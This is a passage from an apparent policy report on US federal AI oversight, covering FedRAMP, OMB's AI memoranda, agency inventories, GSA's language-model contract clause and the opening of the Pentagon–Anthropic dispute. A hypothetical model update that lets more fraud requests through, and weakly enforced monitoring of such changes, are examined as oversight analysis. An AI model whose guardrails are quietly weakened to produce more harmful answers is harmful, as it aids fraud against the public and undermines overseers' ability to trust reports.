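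The obvious remedy is to finish the central review before anyone uses the product. The drawback is that a long wait would have kept the Justice Department's records in the old government data centres, which it saw as worse than the cloud. A central body could reduce this problem by letting one agency start with a capped number of users and less sensitive data. FedRAMP's direct route makes review before use possible. On the sponsored route, FedRAMP still requires a signed agency approval before the supplier can apply, as it did in 2020. That should matter less after June 2027, when the old process closes to new applicants. But Will reported that no service at GCC High's level had come through the new process by early November 2026.

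A provisional approval could also expire on a fixed date, so that reviewers could stop a product just by not renewing its approval. If the Justice Department's approval had lasted 18 months, Microsoft would have had to produce the diagrams by late 2021 or publicly ask for an extension. But an agency with no alternative will always ask for the extension, so an expiry date needs a tested and funded plan for switching products.

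Under FedRAMP's new *Marketplace Listing* (2026) rules, if a product is listed before it is certified, the supplier has two years to schedule an assessment before FedRAMP takes the listing down. GCC High would have met this deadline easily, because its assessor had finished before FedRAMP's review began. Suppliers must also report progress every quarter, but against goals they set themselves, and FedRAMP describes the exercise as more of a marketing challenge than a compliance one.

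A published deadline for documents would probably have helped most with GCC High, and it would need few resources. FedRAMP now requires applicants to submit recent evidence, including an assessment from the previous three months, but that rule doesn't limit how long reviewers wait for missing documents. A central body could list the required documents in advance, which would answer Microsoft's complaint about standards, and set a deadline for each. The public listing could then show which ones were late. For more than three years, buyers who looked up GCC High saw its authorisation listed as "in process". They might have chosen differently if the entry had shown that FedRAMP was still waiting for the encryption diagrams.

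## The White House budget office's rules for federal AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which created FedRAMP, has also written rules for AI. These rules come closer to the three safety duties than FedRAMP does, because they require agencies to test and monitor their riskiest AI systems and publish a list of the AI they use. OMB instructs the heads of agencies and relies mostly on the agencies' own reports to learn what they did. It doesn't approve individual purchases or examine products.

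### How OMB binds agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget and oversees the management of federal agencies. Its director sends agencies instructions in numbered memoranda, so M-25-21 was the 21st of the 2025 fiscal year. The authority for a memorandum usually comes from a statute or an executive order that tells OMB to write guidance on a subject, and agencies have to follow that guidance. OMB can issue a memorandum within months, and the next administration can replace it just as fast.

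The instructions apply to agencies and do not directly bind suppliers. If OMB wants a software firm to hand over test results, it must tell agencies to ask for them, and each agency must write the request into its tenders and contracts. GSA's October 2026 clause for language models now puts some of these duties into contracts, but before that agencies had to draft their own wording.

| Date | Event |
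|---|---|
| March 2024 | OMB issues M-24-10, on using AI |
| Autumn 2024 | OMB issues M-24-18, on buying AI |
| 3 April 2025 | M-25-21 and M-25-22 replace them |
| 11 December 2025 | OMB issues M-26-04, on language models |
| 11 March 2026 | Deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies under M-26-04 |
| 3 April 2026 | Deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI under M-25-21 |
| 11 December 2027 | M-26-04 expires unless OMB extends it |

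### What changed in April 2025

The Biden administration issued the 2024 memoranda. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* notes that agencies had to send OMB proof of their progress on purchasing by March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the rules, and weeks later OMB replaced both memoranda. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) now covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) (M-25-22) covers how they buy it. In the White House's announcement (2025), an official blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

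The new rules still required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories and apply minimum safeguards to risky systems. M-25-22 also told agencies to settle in their contracts who owns the data and intellectual property, and suggested that they require suppliers to update their disclosures when adding new AI features. This suggestion addresses the problem of suppliers adding AI to products that agencies have already bought.

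The main change was in which systems need the safeguards. Under the 2024 rules, a system counted as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" if it controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Under M-25-21, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a system counts as "high-impact" only if its output is a principal basis for the outcome. Agencies decide whether their own systems meet this test.

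### The duties for high-impact AI

A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, employment and other services.

Before it deploys such a system, an agency must test it, assess its likely effects and have it independently reviewed. Afterwards the agency must monitor it for harm, train the staff who operate it and keep a fail-safe to limit damage. It must also let people appeal decisions that affect them and let users give feedback. An agency that can't meet these conditions has to stop or pause the system, according to the National Law Review. OMB gave agencies a year to comply, until 3 April 2026.

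An agency can waive a requirement for a particular system, for example because meeting it would "create an unacceptable impediment" to a critical operation. It must tell OMB and publish its reasons. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes only one waiver in detail, which the Energy Department's chief AI officer granted to the department itself and then reported to OMB.

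Agencies can also avoid the duties by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. Suppose software ranks 2,000 applicants for a post and a manager reads only the top 50 applications. The ranking alone eliminates the other 1,950 people, but an official could argue that it isn't the principal basis for the decision because the manager decides. Employment is on OMB's list, but in August 2026 the federal personnel office told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

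The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who contributed to the Biden administration's rules, thinks "principal basis" is hard to apply to systems that combine software with human judgement. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she suggested it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Her test would cover many harmless tools, such as software that sorts a caseworker's files by date, but it would be harder to game.

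The results so far support her on consistency. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement didn't label a use high-impact unless it was the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labelled similar uses high-impact and noted that the output wasn't the sole basis. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) labels its call-centre voicebot high-impact. Sanders and Schneier (2026) point out in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that the VA hasn't given that label to an AI it is developing to listen to crisis-line calls and assess callers' risk of suicide.

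### M-26-04 and "unbiased" models

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It set two principles for any large language model that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

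OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, turned the principles into purchasing rules. Agencies must ask every bidder offering a language model for four things:

1. An acceptable use policy.
2. A model, system or data card, which is a document that typically summarises how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on standard tests.
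3. Guides or tutorials for users.
4. A way for users to report answers that break the principles, which can be as simple as an inbox.

An agency may ask for more if it thinks the planned use warrants it, such as for a chatbot that talks to the public. The optional items include the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers, the methods and results of bias tests, records of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and any changes a reseller has made to the developer's model. OMB discourages requests for sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

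OMB also tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, meaning important enough that a supplier can lose the contract for breaching them. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) adds that a supplier could face liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises firms that knowingly make false claims for government money.

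The requirements apply to any language model an agency buys, whatever the price, including one built into another product. They don't apply to national security systems, models under free open-source licences, or AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. OMB asks agencies to add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending those contracts.

Although the order is about politics, the documents are much like those an agency would want for safety. A red-teaming record shows who attacked the model, how, and what happened, whether they were looking for partisan answers or for help with a cyberattack. But OMB says that any requests beyond the minimum should concern the two principles, so an agency that wanted to ask more about cyberattacks would need to find its authority elsewhere. It can still use the documents more broadly when it compares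 bids, if the tender says so.

A future administration could keep the forms and ask about dangerous capabilities. It could also ask about some political concern of its own.

### Who likes the rules and who doesn't

Jose Arrieta, a former federal technology executive who now runs a company, called M-26-04 "an early Christmas gift" for procurement staff and for AI firms that build in safeguards. He told Federal News Network that it would give officials a justification for asking vendors harder questions about how they made their models. He also listed questions that OMB had left open, including how an agency would audit a model and which kinds of failure would justify ending a contract.

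Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, shares the goal of trustworthy models but thinks the rules are too weak to achieve it. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she objects that suppliers evaluate their own models. OMB doesn't say how detailed a model card must be, and a developer can tune its model to do well on the benchmarks it reports. M-25-22 requires independent evaluation, she writes, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it.

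Hickok's main example is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and the later card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Her group and others had warned OMB that Grok had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. A White House official told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". By March 2026, according to Hickok, the administration had imposed none and was still expanding its use of Grok.

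Hickok finds the concession for existing contracts more worrying. By December 2025, 43 agencies had already signed up for GSA's cheap AI deals. xAI's deal runs for 18 months from September 2025, so unless someone amends it sooner, the new terms may not apply to it until about March 2027, nine months before M-26-04 expires.

Hickok is less persuasive on feedback. She objects that reports of bad answers will go to the supplier, which has an interest in ignoring them. That is true of the supplier's inbox, but OMB also requires agencies to set up their own process for staff to report such answers. However, neither channel has to lead to a public record, and members of the public may have no way to report bad answers to the agency.

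### What 3,611 entries reveal

Every year agencies must list their AI uses, including those still in development and those they have retired. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can leave out national security uses. The combined list for 2025, which OMB last updated on 14 April 2026, has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Some of the growth since 2024 comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mostly because it began to include research.

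Agencies labelled 445 of the uses, about 12%, as high-impact. VA accounts for 215 of these, the Justice Department for 114 and Homeland Security for 55. The health department reported the most uses of any agency, 447, and labelled two of them high-impact. OMB presumes another 110 uses to be high-impact, but the agencies decided they were not.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* sorted the agencies' answers about safeguards for the 445.

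| Safeguard | In place | In progress | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 317 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 317 |

Agencies said an appeal process did not apply to the remaining 34 uses. They reported that they had finished testing for only one in ten high-impact uses.

These figures probably make the agencies look worse than they are. A blank field doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, and many of the 445 systems were not yet in operation, so agencies still had time to test them. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to submit their lists by 22 December, more than three months before the safeguards became compulsory, and the combined file may not include everything they added later. VA, for example, said in April that it had filled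 in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems.

Brookings avoided the first of these problems by looking only at deployed high-impact uses, and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. The 2024 figures were no better. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reported that 206 of the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses on an early version of that year's list had received extra time to comply. Agencies had asked for more time especially to complete independent evaluations and impact assessments, and two years after the first rules many still had not reported completing them.

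### What agencies did at the April deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline of 3 April 2026. Some had stopped using certain AI systems. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't comply, and VA retired four high-impact systems or moved them back into development. NASA said it had removed its noncompliant uses, though its one remaining high-impact system still had no completed independent review.

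Other agencies decided that some of their AI uses were no longer high-impact, which freed those uses from the safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Energy Department did it for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These may have been fair corrections, since "high-impact" is an odd label for a general office assistant. Brookings also found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between the 2024 and 2025 lists, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

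Five departments neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated list: Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation. Justice and Homeland Security together account for 38% of high-impact uses. One of these uses is Mobile Fortify, an app immigration agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. Homeland Security had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which explains some delay. But in October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) still judged in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.

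Waivers were rare. The one that FedScoop described covers a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Department of Energy doesn't class this tool as high-impact, so the tool shouldn't have needed a waiver. An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards has little reason to publish a waiver and a justification when it can label a tool as not high-impact instead, so the low number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance.

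### Late purchasing rules and the Energy Department's version

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies under M-26-04. At least two large departments missed the deadline, judging by their own documents. Energy issued its instruction on 8 May, eight weeks late. The Pentagon, whose ordinary office systems are not exempt, issued its guidance on 20 October, more than seven months late (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). It called compliance mandatory but let its branches adapt the template wording to each purchase. Other agencies may also have been late, or may have met the deadline with unpublished internal documents.

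The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how much an agency can add to OMB's four documents. Before inviting bids, the office that wants an AI system must assess the system's effects on civil rights, privacy and security, and rate its impact as low, moderate or high. A high-impact purchase needs written agreement from the chief AI officer, a legal review and approval from the cybersecurity office before the department can award the contract. Every system must pass tests for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before it goes into use.

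The attached contract clause also covers all three safety duties. The supplier must document known failures, give users a way to report harmful or false answers, warn the department before making major changes, and check its compliance every year. If it breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend the feature or record the failure for future buyers to see. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every level.

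The clause requires the supplier to run bias tests but leaves it unclear who chooses them, describing them as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". The supplier hands over the results only when the department asks. The instruction covers only purchases in which AI is a "predominant function", whereas OMB also wants information about models inside other software.

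The largest gap is that the instruction leaves out management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. The department said the policy was difficult to apply to research and promised further guidance. So the sites behind its two relabelled systems and its waiver don't have to use the clause.

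The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote five clauses, including one on continuous testing and one on high-impact AI. They are for purchases above the micro-purchase threshold, the small sum below which officials can buy with little formality. Judging by price alone, none of them would cover a $1 chatbot deal.

GAO has found that agencies also develop more advanced AI systems through agreements that federal purchasing regulations don't govern, so the clauses may not apply to some AI.

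### When an agency ignores OMB

M-25-21 requires an agency to stop using an AI system that doesn't comply. But the agency itself judges whether the system complies, and OMB has not publicly forced any agency to switch one off. FedScoop's account of the April deadline mentions no sanction against the departments that missed it. OMB behaved much the same way over FedRAMP, where it began to collect regular reports on unauthorised cloud services only years after GAO had told it to check.

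Oversight falls largely to people outside OMB. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact AI uses in the spring, and in September its inspector general, an internal watchdog, told it to classify its uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Inspectors general and GAO can only recommend changes, though they can embarrass an agency into acting. One benefit of the policy is that OMB publishes the combined file, which allowed researchers and reporters to count the blank fields. But most entries describe a system in about a sentence, which isn't enough for an outsider to tell whether it works.

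OMB has a stronger tool in its annual review of agencies' budget requests. It could refuse to support funding for a high-impact system until the agency shows its test results. This would be a spending approval like the one Britain abolished, with the same risk of delay, but it would apply to a few hundred systems instead of thousands of routine purchases.

Two smaller changes would take much less work. OMB could reject any inventory entry for a deployed high-impact system that leaves the safeguard fields blank. It could also review the 110 uses that agencies themselves exempted from the high-impact category, which a few people could probably read in a week or two, and require its consent for such exemptions.

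## The General Services Administration's contract clause for language models

OMB's AI rules bind suppliers only when each agency writes them into its own contracts, and at least two large departments did that late. Agencies buy through contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) has already negotiated, so GSA can save them most of this work by changing the terms for all of them at once. Since 19 October 2026, GSA has required the clause GSAR 552.239-7001 in new contracts for language models. The clause addresses all three safety duties and gives agencies a right to test the models they buy, but it can't require them to test.

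### One change to many contracts

An agency that orders a chat assistant through GSA's central catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule, gets GSA's clauses with the product. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the clause for the schedule and for other government-wide contracts such as OASIS+, which agencies use to hire professional services firms. The first draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA, so the same wording would protect a cabinet department and a commission with 30 staff and no AI specialist.

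Leaving GSA contracts would be expensive for suppliers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) states that the group's members make a significant percentage of all sales through GSA contracts. Lawfare expects other agencies to use the clause as a template because it is the most visible AI clause proposed for government-wide contracts.

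GSA put the clause into force through a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published regulations for a whole category of contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) allows GSA's buyers to use new wording immediately and requires them to use it from a set date until GSA either rescinds it or makes it a formal regulation. Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, signed the memo in January 2026 as part of a drive to cut procurement rules. The memo did not contain the AI clause until late September, when GSA added it and gave buyers three weeks before its use became mandatory.

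The deviation requires the clause in any invitation to bid that GSA issues on or after the effective date. For an existing contract, the contracting officer (the official with authority to sign and change it) may add the clause "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the supplier something in return. An agency with two years left on an older contract could therefore go without the clause until renewal.

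GSA has promised formal rulemaking, which would make the clause harder to withdraw, but has given no dates.

### How the wording changed between March and October

GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and a heavily revised one on 17 June. In the notice published with the second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA said it wanted comments before deciding whether to use a deviation, formal rulemaking or both. It received more than 75 over the summer.

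| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI, including tools a contractor uses to do the work | Language models that process government data | Language models the government is buying |
| 72-hour notice | Confirmed or suspected security incident | Security incident | Material violation of the clause |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" | "Unbiased AI principles" | Reasonable efforts to be factual and objective |
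| Government tests | Own benchmarks, at any time | Own benchmarks | Own benchmarks, including for safety |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Other firms bound | Any firm providing the AI | Firms in four listed roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Open models | No exception, and a ban on foreign AI | Duties reached open-weight developers | Exception from foreign-control terms for fully open models |

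The March version of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was very broad. It would have required a firm hired to clean up an agency's database to disclose, within 30 days of winning the contract, any AI coding tool it used, and to stop using the tool if a foreign company had developed any part of it. By October GSA had excluded contractors' internal tools from the clause, provided the government neither receives nor uses them. But the October clause is broader in one respect. It expressly covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature, whereas the June draft had an exception for some AI embedded in common commercial products, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

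The March draft of the clause barred AI systems from refusing tasks because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though it would not have required suppliers to retrain their models. The ban would have used central purchasing power to push suppliers to remove a safeguard. Hayes, Shirley and Timm, lawyers who advise contractors, read it as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits. The law firm Jones Walker objected that most commercial models have safety guardrails built in at a level that a contract cannot override. The same draft required suppliers to report any change that weakened those guardrails, so a supplier that complied with the ban might have had to report doing so to the government. GSA removed the ban in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

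GSA took longer to remove the political wording. It had to include something because of the president's order on "woke AI". In March it asked for neutral models that did not favour "ideological dogmas", citing diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that firms including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the principles in the June draft. Four civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also objected in a joint letter.

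In October GSA replaced most of this with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman, who thought the old requirement was technically and contractually unworkable, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Suppliers must still hand over documents and testing methods connected with the principles when an agency asks.

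### Which firms the clause reaches

Few companies that sell an AI product to government make every part of it, so the June draft listed the roles involved. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties would reach model developers, operators, integrators and service providers, some of which might have no contract connecting them to the sale.

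The requirement to pass the clause on to developers caused the most trouble for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. If a contractor runs such a model on its own servers, the developer never sees the agency's data and may not know that the contractor exists, so the contractor has nobody to pass the clause to. In its comments, PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called these obligations unworkable. Nvidia wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to exempt developers of open models that host no service.

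GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle. The October clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies goods or services for the contract and also handles government data. This covers a company that uses its servers to answer an agency's questions, but probably not one that only posted a file online.

The exception for open models covers only the terms on a model's origin, ownership and foreign control. To qualify as "fully open", a model needs public training data and code as well as public weights, and many downloadable models come without their training data. Will reported that GSA left models with only public weights out of the exception. It is unclear how this fits with the new definition of a subcontractor, since the developer of a downloaded model usually handles no government data. In practice, the contractor may have to answer for the origin of any open-weight model it chooses.

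The prime contractor remains responsible throughout. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and it shows compliance through flowdown clauses, documented checks and attestations from those subcontractors. An agency may therefore receive signed statements about a model that no one has examined.

### The duties now in force

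The contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. The March draft applied this deadline to security incidents and required daily updates until the contractor resolved them. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the June draft. A violation of the clause is different from a security incident. A supplier that used an agency's prompts to train its next model would have to report it even if nobody had broken into its systems. If a hacker got past a supplier that had followed every term, the clause's 72-hour duty might not apply, although FedRAMP's separate reporting rules would cover many such cases.

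The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes answers less truthful, or worsens the model's performance. The notice must cover what changed and why, how the supplier evaluated the change, and what harm it found. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days run from when the supplier identifies the change, so the notice may arrive after the model's behaviour has changed.

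This duty bears more directly on safety than any other term in the clause, and the March draft already contained it in much the same words. Most of the public argument over the clause concerned data, ownership, politics and foreign models.

Before a contractor replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the agency side-by-side access to the old and new versions, lasting at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access. Commercial practice can allow more time. Zava notes that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring one of its Claude models on 30 November 2026.

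When a product searches files, calls other software or chooses between several models before answering, the contractor must make a summary of the recorded steps available to the agency, including the sources retrieved and an audit trail. This applies only to steps that the system already records. GSA acknowledges in the clause that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The warning is sensible because a tidy log can give a reviewer too much confidence. If the product can't produce the summary when the contract begins, the contractor may build the feature later and offer an interim substitute.

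The clause lets the government run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, on the product as its own staff use it. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for these assessments, whereas the March draft required the contractor to provide them. The government can also suspend use at any time. If it ends a contract because of the supplier's failure, the supplier may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

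The June revision added the cap on a supplier's liability for removal costs. It also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before such a termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The March version had no cap, but the liability applied only when a supplier broke the "unbiased AI principles", so a supplier whose model had become dangerous would not have owed removal costs under that term.

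The final clause makes it easier for an agency to suspend a model. The two drafts allowed suspension until the supplier dealt with the model's performance problems, which implied that the agency had to identify some. The final wording has no such condition. Suspension may now be the most useful power in the clause, because an agency can act while it is still unsure what has gone wrong.

### A model update that refuses less

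Suppose an integrator sells a benefits agency a writing assistant under a $2 million order. The assistant runs on a model that another company developed and hosts. The developer then updates the model. In the developer's own tests, the old version refused 96 of every 100 requests for help with fraud, such as drafting a fake letter from a bank. The new version refuses 88, so harmful answers have tripled from four in 100 to 12.

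The developer may have had a decent reason for the update. It may have been meant to stop the model from refusing legitimate requests, such as a fraud investigator asking what a scam letter looks like.

The developer is the most likely to notice the side effect, because it has the test results. The integrator would notice only if it ran similar tests on its own product. Agency staff probably wouldn't notice, since few of them ask an AI office assistant to help with fraud. The developer handles the agency's data, so the clause should bind it through the flowdown, and the integrator should hear about the change. But a supplier that never measures refusals can't identify a fall in them, so the seven-day period would not begin.

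As prime contractor, the integrator must tell the agency if the change is material, but it makes that judgment itself and has a commercial reason to decide that the change isn't. It might argue that the overall refusal rate is still close to 90%, while the agency would point out that harmful answers have tripled. Lawfare found a similar weakness in the June draft's data protections, which let the contractor classify its own records without documenting how. A numerical threshold would help. For example, GSA could require notice whenever harmful answers on a standard test rise by more than a set amount, such as half.

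If the contracting officer receives the notice, the agency can run its own test, ask for the developer's evaluation, or tell staff to stop using the assistant the same day. If the developer is still running the old version, the agency can also ask to keep using it while comparing the two.

Ending the contract for cause is less certain. The clause requires the supplier to report weaker guardrails, and a supplier that reports them on time has arguably complied. The agency would have a better case if the integrator had known about them for a month without reporting them. That could be a material violation, which the integrator would then have 72 hours to report. The agency could seek up to $500,000, a quarter of the order's value, towards the cost of removing the system.

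For the notice to be useful, the agency also has to act on it. Contracting officers specialize in buying, and the notice may describe an evaluation that only a machine-learning engineer can judge. The clause imposes its reporting duties on suppliers, so a supplier can meet them by sending a notice that no one at the agency reads.

### Who will run the tests

The March draft gave the right to test to "the Government", meaning every body that buys through GSA, but named no office to do the testing, so the right could easily go unused. Agencies had reported finishing tests on few of their high-impact AI uses, and testing an ordinary office assistant is less urgent than testing most of those.

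A basic test is fairly cheap to run. To detect the change in the fraud example, an agency could send 300 harmful requests to each version and count the harmful answers. It would expect about 12 from the old model and 36 from the new one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It is harder to write requests that resemble real misuse, score the answers consistently and replace the requests when they leak. Doing that separately in dozens of agencies would be wasteful. Zava tells private buyers that without their own test suite, "an evaluation window is just a countdown", and the same applies to a small federal agency.

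The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's unit for evaluating advanced models, is the natural source of shared tests. Many of the buyers will never employ an evaluator, so cooperation between the Center and GSA probably matters more to the clause's success than any further change in its wording. The benefits agency would still have to check for itself whether the assistant describes the agency's rules correctly.

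The testing right also starts late. It covers the system as the supplier has deployed it for government users, so it mainly helps an agency that has already bought the product. An agency that wants to test rival models before choosing one has to put that in its tender. GSA could instead test each model before listing it in the catalogue. That would take longer, but the tests would happen when refusing a model is least disruptive for the government. FedRAMP's experience with Microsoft's GCC High shows how quickly that opportunity can pass.

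### Objections that GSA did not accept

BSA, a trade association for software companies, asked GSA to rely on widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed standards written by the government. The complaint is fair, because a firm could lose its federal customers over a test it has never seen, and it can't easily correct a fault without seeing the answers that failed. Under the March draft, the government could share results to help a supplier fix problems, but it could keep its questions and methods secret.

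GSA reserved the option to use its own benchmarks, and it was right to do so for safety tests, because developers can tune a model to published questions. As a reasonable compromise, it could publish what each test measures, a few sample questions and the pass mark, and keep the rest secret.

The same sentence of the clause also allows political tests, for which secrecy is harder to defend. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use the phrase to reject suppliers whose models produce output they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the pared-back clause still leaves some room for this, but less than the earlier drafts did. If the benchmark is secret and the government can suspend use at any time, a supplier would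 have trouble showing that it had lost customers over politics and not over safety.

PSC had also asked for a phased start. GSA set one mandatory date, but contracts will pick up the clause at different times, and suppliers get some leeway over features they haven't built yet. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation welcomed many of the October changes but still saw several areas that could keep technology companies out of the government market. That risk is real because a supplier that refuses the terms stops being an option for many agencies at once.

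GSA has mostly answered critics by changing the text. In its notice about the March draft, GSA told suppliers that it would consider their comments but issue no formal response. In October, a spokesperson said the revisions would "reduce duplicative compliance burdens" and make the clause more workable for commercial firms. GSA also doesn't expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the changes. In January, Koses had suggested that people use AI tools to compare old and new versions of GSA's rules.

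### The first weeks after 19 October

Within days of the clause becoming compulsory, GSA announced new AI deals under OneGov, its programme for negotiating government-wide deals directly with technology companies. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported on 23 October that a Maryland firm would offer agencies discounted software licences and pilots until September 2028. Four days later, Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported a 40% discount on agencies' metered use of Claude, with no minimum purchase.

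Whether the clause applies to a new contract depends on when GSA invited bids, not on the date of the deal. For an existing agreement, such as the one Anthropic's deal expanded, the contracting officer decides. GSA scheduled Refresh 34, an update to its main catalogue that contains the clause, for 6 November.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well the clause works. Suppliers send their notices to contracting officers, and the clause creates no public register of them. Under the March draft, the government's test questions and data counted as government data, and the government generally could not disclose suppliers' confidential documents. An agency could suspend a model for a week over a safety fault, and another agency using the same model might never find out. GSA could fix much of this by publishing a quarterly count of seven-day notices, tests and suspensions, and by forwarding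 each safety notice to every agency that uses the model.

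## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits

A government can use its purchasing power to make a supplier remove safeguards as well as add them. In the winter of 2025–26 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the AI developer Anthropic to drop its remaining limits on military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic kept two of them, and the department went much further than switching suppliers. One federal court has since ruled for the company and another for the government.

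### Two uses that stayed off limits

Much of the record is public because Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

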